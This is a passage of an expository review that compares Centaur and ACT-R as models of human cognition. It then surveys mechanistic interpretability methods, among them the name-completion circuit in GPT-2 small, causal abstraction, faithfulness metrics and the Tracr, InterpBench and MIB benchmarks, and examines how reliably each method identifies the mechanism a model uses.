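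Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur in this way and reached a more favourable conclusion. In the two-step task, its simulated players varied in how they learned, much as people do. They also used the horizon task, in which people explore the less familiar option more when they have more choices left. Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the horizon task too, but found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Binz and colleagues had estimated how strongly Centaur favoured the more informative option, whereas Namazova and colleagues counted how often it picked the better option on each trial. Both groups may have reported their measurements correctly, but the task was designed to reveal the effect that Centaur did not reproduce.

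The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test and made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A specialised model did better at predicting people's choices and at making its own, but this time it had an advantage because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to other people doing the same test.

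### A model without a theory

A low average score can hide failures like these, because the trials that matter most to a theory may be a small share of the total. Bowers and colleagues (2025) raised a similar concern in the first of three objections in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argued that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, so it was unclear whether it reproduced the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories.

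Their second objection is that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind and behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes or gives absurd instructions. O'Grady (2025), in a news story for *Science*, reported that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Excess memory is a general problem with using language models to simulate people. Oh and Linzen (2026) note that such models can recall particular words from many pages earlier, which no human reader can do. ACT-R has memory decay built in, whereas Centaur has to learn about human forgetting from transcripts, and may not forget at all in cases they don't cover.

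Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that this makes Centaur a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Several of them, including Lebiere, Pirolli and Stocco, have worked on ACT-R or the Common Model, so they are defending a rival programme. Their best argument is that a theory should rule out some possible behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to recall events more easily as time passes, or to remember long lists better than short ones. If someone compiled a version of Psych-101 in which people did these things, Centaur's method would very likely produce a model that predicted their behaviour just as well. Centaur's success on the real data is therefore evidence that human choices are regular, but it doesn't explain why they have those particular regularities.

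They also object that nobody has given people the text version of the experiments. People saw pictures and had to respond in time, while Centaur processes a written description of the task, so even when their results match, they have not done the same task.

ACT-R's developers state a mechanism, but ACT-R's good fits may be weak evidence for that mechanism. Centaur's scores on new people are better evidence of predictive accuracy than most of ACT-R's fits, but Centaur has no stated mechanism for them to support. For example, an ACT-R modeller can attribute slower recall after a delay to decay, whereas Centaur might predict the slower recall correctly without explaining it.

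Bowers and colleagues' third objection is that Centaur would not give psychologists an explanation even if it behaved like a person. Binz has largely accepted this. When The New York Times (2025) asked him whether the system pointed to a new theory of the mind, he replied that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". In the same article, *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the Stanford psychologist Russ Poldrack called Centaur the first model that can do all these types of task the way a human subject does.

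Binz and colleagues' better answer is an example of how a model that only predicts can help find an explanation. People in one experiment chose between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe how people were choosing. It proposed that they counted the positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This strategy fitted people's choices better than the strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur did.

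The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the proposed rule did not. In all these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. Suppose the best expert likes only product A, and the second and third like only product B. Counting favours B by 2 to 1. The other strategy weights the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which favours A by 1 to 0.75. Averaging the two equally gives B 1.375 and A 1, so B still leads, but by less. With a typical amount of randomness in people's choices, the share choosing A might rise from 12 to 32 per cent.

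The new model fitted about as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better. It is also simple enough that we could learn from its errors. The team built it by inspecting some of the same choices it then had to fit, so it needs to be tested on new people. If it passes, the small model will provide the explanation, and Centaur will have helped by showing how much was left to explain.

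### Looking for a mechanism inside Centaur

Centaur is a computer program, so some internal mechanism must produce its outputs. Binz and colleagues hope to study that mechanism with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a larger number of simpler patterns that researchers can try to name. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out the irony that scientists who could not understand the brain now need scientific models of their models of it.

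The way Centaur was fine-tuned might make the work easier. At each layer it changes, fine-tuning adds a correction that passes through only eight numbers for each word or piece of a word. These corrections account for all the differences between Centaur and Llama, so researchers could study what the eight numbers represent and how altering them changes the predictions. The corrections operate on what Llama has already computed, though, so a full explanation would also have to include much of Llama.

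Even a complete account of how Centaur works would explain people only if they work the same way. Researchers might find that a few parts of the network copy the person's last choice, and that disabling them removes most of Centaur's lead over the specialised models. They would then have confirmed Xie and Zhu's suspicion but learned little about how people decide. Or they might find a part that tracks how much better or worse each outcome was than expected, a quantity that people use to learn from reward, according to many theories. This would be more interesting, but Llama could have learned to track it from text about gambling, and fine-tuning would keep it if it improved the predictions, whether or not anything in a person's head corresponds to it.

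Binz and colleagues rightly propose treating such findings as hypotheses about people and then testing them in new experiments. The experiments would have to look for an effect, such as a characteristic error or delay, that follows from the hypothesis but not from Centaur's predictive accuracy alone. Delays will be hard to derive from Centaur because it does the same amount of computation for easy and difficult choices.

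## Circuits in language models tested by intervention

Interpretability researchers can read and change all of a network's activations, the numbers its internal parts compute for a given input. They can also replay the same input as often as they need, because the network doesn't get tired or learn from earlier runs. Borst and Taatgen's group, by contrast, had to infer from brain scans whether ten people were keeping an intermediate result in mind.

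Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) begin *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by imagining neuroscientists with unlimited access to brains. They note that many philosophers and scientists have argued that these neuroscientists would probably still be far from explaining thought. The neuroscientists would still have to work out which algorithm the brain carries out and which patterns of activity represent its steps. Research on neural networks can show whether this pessimism is justified.

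### Completing a sentence with the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for an algorithm in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and the gap between two words' logits determines how much more probable one is than the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

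Three steps are enough for this task: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that these steps are carried out by 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's.

They found these heads by swapping activations. For each sentence they made a second version with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the second version contains no clue about which name should come next. They ran the model on both versions, then reran it on the original, replacing the value one head passes to one later part of the model with the value from the second version. If Mary's lead shrinks, that connection normally carries information the model uses.

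Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and first found three "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the end of the sentence. To check that these heads copy, the researchers calculated what each would output if it took all its information from a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Four other heads make the name movers attend less to "John", and these depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. ACT-R's account of solving an equation has a similar chain of internal steps, but in the language model the researchers could disturb each step separately.

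When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, Mary's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. An intervention can therefore change the mechanism it is meant to reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary for a behaviour if removing the part makes the behaviour disappear. By that definition the name movers are unnecessary, although they have the strongest direct effect on the answer when the model runs normally.

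### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by disabling every attention head outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is.

Faithfulness is how much of the full network's performance the circuit reproduces. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

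| Invented sentence | Correct name's lead, full network | Correct name's lead, circuit alone | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 80% |
| C | 1.0 | 1.7 | 170% |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.7 | |

The circuit's faithfulness is 2.7 divided by 3.0, or 90 per cent. The real circuit's average lead was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full network, so its faithfulness was 87 per cent.

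A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score and still leave out half the mechanism. This would happen if a network contained two identical circuits, each able to do the task alone, and a researcher found only one. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to respond alike when both lose the same heads. The two did respond alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that made the two leads differ by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead.

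Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference under some condition. All 26 passed, but some changed the lead by only about 1 per cent of its original size. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct name, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone could not show which was the better account.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the right name by detecting which one occurs twice, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought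 of this test without knowing the circuit. The result is still better support for the circuit than the faithfulness score, because the model could easily have kept preferring the right name, which would have contradicted the prediction.

### What replaces the missing parts

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but had tested it by disabling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues disabled only the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions it specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full network does, so it is not a close copy. Scores were lower when they took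 the replacement values from one other sentence instead of an average, and also when they replaced activations at every word position.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. In the invented example, dividing one average by the other gives 90 per cent, but averaging the three percentages gives 110. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's score also rose substantially when they averaged percentages. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full network's lead was close to zero.

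Some of these choices change what the test measures as well as the score. Replacing activations with averages preserves the information that the next word should be a name, whereas replacing them with zeros destroys it. A circuit that passes the test with zeros must therefore include whatever makes the model produce a name, while one that passes with averages only has to choose between two names. Miller and colleagues conclude that which circuit is best for a set of sentences depends on how the test disables the rest of the model.

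ACT-R's latency factor gave modellers a similar freedom, since each could set it to suit the data. Circuit researchers can reduce the problem by choosing their method before they see the scores, or by reporting scores from several methods. *Position* (2026) recommends that they also state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One such assumption is that swapping activations doesn't switch on a normally dormant pathway. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how easily this assumption can fail.

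### Explaining the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on this task, so a circuit can get a high average score without reproducing any of them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested 100,000 new sentences and found 884 on which the model preferred the wrong name. With averages as replacements, the original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. It chose the correct name on the rest of those sentences, so it performs the task better than the model but explains the model's mistakes poorly. Cognitive modellers have long used mistakes as evidence, as Polk and Newell did with syllogisms, because many mechanisms can produce the right answers.

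Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts and added 63 combinations of a head and a word position. On 26,000 fresh sentences, this raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the other sentences fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41 per cent of the mistakes. Overall agreement rose from about 98.6 to 98.7 per cent, so the improvement would hardly have shown in a test that didn't measure mistakes separately.

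The additions also revealed that the object word influences the model's answer, which the three-step procedure leaves out. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes, the correct name scored higher again when Zhang and colleagues changed the information that the added heads took from the object word, for example by replacing "bone" with "snack" in "gave a bone to". What John gives should have no effect on who receives it, but in GPT-2 small it affects how strongly the later heads suppress John's name. The three-step procedure therefore predicts the model's failures poorly, although it describes well how the model usually succeeds.

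The circuit that researchers find also depends on the sentences they use to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on larger models. In one, a circuit found from sentences that name the recipient first, like the one about Mary and John, scored 0.87 on such sentences but only 0.54 on sentences that name the giver first. A circuit found from giver-first sentences scored above 0.9 on both kinds. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes this task as the most replicated in the field and uses the original circuit to check whether six automatic methods find the right heads. Given the results on mistakes, an automatic method that finds extra heads may be correcting the original circuit.

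### Starting from an algorithm

Other researchers work in the opposite direction, choosing a candidate algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. They rely on causal abstraction, a relation in which changing a variable of the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Applying i to the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as applying ω(i) to the algorithm and running it.

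One example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and answers yes if both checks give the same result. In the network, two neurons handle the first check. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The two neurons' activations are therefore (0, 0) if the first two inputs are equal, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they aren't.

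For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first check gives yes and the second no, so the answer is no. For 0, 1, 0, 1, the first check gives no, and the two neurons' activations are (0, 1). If a researcher copies those two values into the run on 1, 1, 0, 1, both checks should give no, so the network's answer should change to yes. If it does, the network has passed one interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

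Testing for agreement under interventions is stricter than comparing answers, because a network could answer every question correctly without computing the two checks separately. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, researchers also have to assign each one its own group of neurons, and more than one assignment may work.

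### Counting the explanations that pass

Newell hoped that enough varied data would single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability tests can do this, even with complete access to the network. They chose networks small enough that they could list and test every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

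There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check whether at least one of A and B is true, then check that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B, or B without A. The two methods give the same answers but have different intermediate steps, so they are different mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by deleting every combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical step whose value always fitted the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

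One network can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts anything above 0 as true, the neuron computes "A or B". If only 2 counts as true, it computes "A and B". In a network with two such neurons, one researcher could call the first "or" and the second "and", another could do the reverse, and both accounts would give the right answer for every input.

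Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons in a network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore could not show which algorithm the network uses or where its steps take place.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced both numbers, at least up to four tasks. This supports Newell's argument that a mechanism has less freedom when it must serve many tasks, although many explanations remained.

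These results don't mean that the XOR network has 45,543 different mechanisms. In the invented case, both neurons add their inputs, and the competing interpretations arise because the researchers insist on describing them as logical steps. Some of the 85 circuits may also be parts of one redundant mechanism, since the deletion test checks whether a circuit is sufficient but not whether it is complete. The counts are stronger evidence that the tests are too permissive than that nobody could find out how the network works.

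The networks were also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters continue a repeated sequence. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare words, and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

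The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of word also produced different circuits. To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to use two different rules, and the method correctly detected the difference. They conclude that a circuit search selects from a group of interchangeable circuits. This suggests that the models use the same mechanism for common and rare words, but it also means that a single circuit diagram contains details that depend on the search, and a reader cannot tell which ones.

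### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers often can't match a variable to a few neurons, because its value may depend on a pattern across many of them. They therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and convert the result back into activations before running the rest of the network. Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

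The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one spare in each layer.
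- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because the inputs can be numbered, so can the sets of activations that occur in a layer. There are far more real numbers than such sets, so the map can give each set new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole set. For example, a coordinate that is supposed to contain only the order of the names actually identifies the entire sentence, which determines that order.

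A swap then combines a coordinate from one sentence with the remaining coordinates from another. If this combination never occurs when the network runs normally, the map can convert it into any activations it has not already used. Sutter and colleagues work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap, and choose activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. The third assumption ensures that there are enough suitable activations for every combination to have its own. The network then passes every test, but only because the map already contains the algorithm's outputs.

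Anderson's argument about mental images also relied on translating a state, changing it and translating it back. Hayes-Roth objected that a translation can lose information, but the second assumption removes that objection here. Like Schultheis's Turing machine in ACT-R, the construction shows what is possible when someone uses every freedom the rules allow, not what researchers normally do.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the evidence about untrained networks comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John and a simple algorithm that detects the order of the names. They trained flexible, non-linear maps to match this algorithm to Pythia models, a family of language models built for research. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even when the models' weights were random. Since models with random weights can't do the task, the maps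 must be contributing much of the solution themselves.

In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. On another task, the flexible maps never matched one candidate algorithm better than chance, probably because the maps were still too small. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it.

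### Ruling out false matches

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which prevents the construction in the proof. This is a good rule if networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The rule also doesn't prevent every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can join unrelated features so that they imitate a variable the network doesn't use. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps failed on harder tasks, while more flexible ones were more likely to find false pathways.

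Researchers could instead allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Interpretability researchers have already debated this for probes, which are small models trained to extract information from a network's activations. They proposed several penalties without agreeing on one, because no principle determines how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Choosing the smallest circuit raises the same difficulty, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should disqualify a completely different explanation. Sometimes the simplest explanation isn't even unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with two minimal explanations that mirror each other, like the two ways of labelling the adding neurons.

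Testing on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that has memorised answers will fail this test, while one that has found how the network represents the order of the names should work for any names. But the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs must differ enough from the training inputs to expose memorisation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that passing a test supports an explanation only if the test rules out alternatives that would fail on the question researchers care about.

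Testing new inputs can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every input. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so researchers have few new cases to try. Language models can process an enormous range of texts, so researchers are more likely to find a sentence on which two explanations disagree. Zhang and colleagues found useful examples among the sentences the model got wrong.

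A final option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable when the aim is to predict or control a network. An engineer who wants to stop a model from confusing two names needs a change that works on new sentences, and several circuits might suggest such a change.

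*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that a claim about which procedure a network follows requires evidence that singles out one procedure. Partial explanations are also hard to assess because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, an algorithm either is a causal abstraction of a network or isn't. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most searches for a circuit. That works well when the circuits have many connections in common, as theirs did. But the two methods for computing XOR share no intermediate step, so keeping only what they share would leave nothing between the inputs and the answer.

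## Methods tried on systems whose workings are known

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, but they could not check which of them the network used, because nobody had designed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by first trying a method on a system whose design is known and comparing the result with that design.

### A processor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

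Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip would contain. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip running three video games, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

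Jonas and Kording then treated a transistor switching on as if it were a neuron firing, and plotted how often each transistor fired against the brightness of the latest pixel. Neuroscientists use such tuning curves to infer what a neuron responds to. A few transistors had strong tuning, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect the curves reflected differences between stages of the game.

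Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how often many of them fired together. Recordings from neurons show the same pattern, so the pattern reveals little about what a system computes.

Some analyses found real parts of the design. One used earlier activity in some regions to predict later activity in others, as Hake and others did with brain scans. It correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status signals, but in Pitfall it missed that the accumulator, which holds results, affects the registers. Another analysis reduced all the activity to six patterns, one of which followed the chip's clock. Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock because they had a list of the chip's known signals to compare the patterns with. None of the analyses revealed the cycle of fetching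 and executing instructions, or how small parts combine into larger ones.

One objection is that brains, unlike processors, are noisy, highly parallel and evolved, and their regions may be more specialised. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no part that a researcher can't reach.

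A better objection is that starting up video games is a poor experiment, because it uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using these analyses on complicated behaviour than against the analyses themselves. It provides little evidence about ACT-R's approach, which starts with a proposed design. Jonas and Kording think testing the right structure would be fairly easy if someone could guess it.

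### Recovering a model from its own data

Cognitive modellers check their methods on artificial data. They choose a model's parameters, run the model to simulate an experiment, and then fit it to the simulated results as if the results had come from people. If the fit returns roughly the parameters they chose, they have some reason to trust the method on real data.

Fitting a model to data it generated can fail to recover the parameters that were used, and ACT-R's retrieval equation, T = F·e⁻ᴬ, is a simple example. The link strength S adds the same amount to the activation A of every fact linked to all the items in view. Suppose a modeller simulates retrieval times (T) for such facts with F = 0.35 and S = 2, then tries to estimate F and S from those times. Raising S to 2.93 shortens every retrieval time by the same proportion, and raising F to 0.89 cancels the change. Both pairs predict the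 same times, so no amount of data on retrieval times for these facts can show which pair the modeller used.

Error rates can't distinguish the two sets of values if the modeller also estimates the retrieval threshold τ, because raising τ from 0 to 0.93 leaves the error rates unchanged too. Both sets also satisfy the usual relation F = 0.35e^τ. The modeller has to get one of the values from another source, as Anderson and Bothell's group did for the sentence experiment.

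The same method can show whether an experiment could distinguish two theories. Modellers simulate data from each theory, fit both to every data set, and count how often the one that produced the data wins. Suppose a flexible model wins on 95 of 100 data sets that it produced, but also on 40 of 100 that a strict model produced. If the flexible model then wins on real data, its odds are multiplied by only 95/40, or about 2.4. A win for the strict model would multiply its odds by 60/5, or 12.

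Townsend's serial and parallel searches produce total times with the same distribution, so comparing the two models on simulated data would identify the correct one no more often than chance. A modeller could learn this before testing anyone. But even when a method reliably identifies the model that generated the data, this only shows that it works when one of the simulated models is right, and real people may not follow any of them.

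### Networks with a planted mechanism

For neural networks, the counterpart of simulating data from a known model is to build a network that carries out a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve represent the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so researchers know exactly where each variable is.

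Tracr can also produce networks with the same behaviour but different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two programs that detect the letter pair "ab". One has a single rule for the pair, while the other checks separately for a previous "a" and a current "b" and combines the results. The two compiled networks agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters, so distinguishing them requires examining their internals.

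Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own location, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping patterns. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to contain the compiled mechanisms. They assigned each step of the program to a part of the new network, made the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and adjusted the network's weights until their outputs always matched.

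This alone doesn't confine the mechanism to the assigned parts. In a network meant to calculate 3x + 2, the assigned part could do the calculation while two other parts add x and subtract x. These two cancel out whenever researchers intervene only on the assigned part, but changing either one would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also intervened on the unassigned parts during training and penalised any effect on the output.

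InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, including one for the task with Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues tried five search methods on 16 of them. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns what parts of the network it can switch off. If we picked one score at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison, which used circuits people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between them.

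Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each activation would change the output. The basic form did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

### The 2025 benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for finding circuits and another for locating variables. It uses four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters and a much smaller network with a planted circuit for the Mary and John task. Only the planted circuit provides a correct answer to compare with. For the other four models, Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and calculated its average distance from a perfect match with the full model.

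| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, same task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Testing each connection separately gave the best result on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. The method can also miss connections that matter only in combination. We can't tell which explanation is right from one planted network, but the table gives us reason not to use faithfulness as a substitute for finding the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues found that another version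 of attribution patching with averaged gradients did best across the whole track.

In the other track, researchers propose an algorithm and try to locate its variables in a language model. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns a linear map from examples of what the algorithm should do. When Mueller and colleagues used it to find and change Gemma 2's representation of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, the output changed as the algorithm predicted 77 per cent of the time, averaged over layers. They got 63 per cent when they instead selected from the model's neurons, and 51 per cent when they selected from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

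Mueller and colleagues also looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying, giving it the carry value from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. With distributed alignment search, such swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time on average in Llama 3.1, and no more often than chance in Gemma 2. They point out that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. Testing the method on a model deliberately built with a carry step would show whether it can find one.

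*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark's secret test data. Combining several search methods improved some of the circuit scores, but no method was best on every measure, and the reported results for the new methods don't include the planted circuit. A non-linear map raised the score for locating the variable for a city's continent in Llama 3.1 from 75 to 83 per cent. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter's theorem to caution that such a map may find variables the model doesn't have.

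Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness as a measure. They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered copies of the same size by swapping some connections for others. They compared each circuit's faithfulness with how often it gave the full network's answer on new inputs.

When the replacements were activations from other inputs, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in at most 9.3 per cent of comparisons between a known circuit and a copy, and in those cases the two had nearly the same accuracy. When the replacements were zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 72 per cent of comparisons for one network. In those cases it agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often than the better circuit did, on average.

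That is a serious failure of the test with zeros. But the contrast with the other test may be exaggerated, because Geng and colleagues also used activations from other inputs to measure agreement. Even with that advantage, the other test gave the worse circuit a higher faithfulness score in 13 to 24 per cent of comparisons between circuits that automatic methods had found in ordinary language models.

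### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Researchers can also test a method on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described what activated each feature, then used that description to pick out the words that activated it. A feature counted as readable if the model succeeded.

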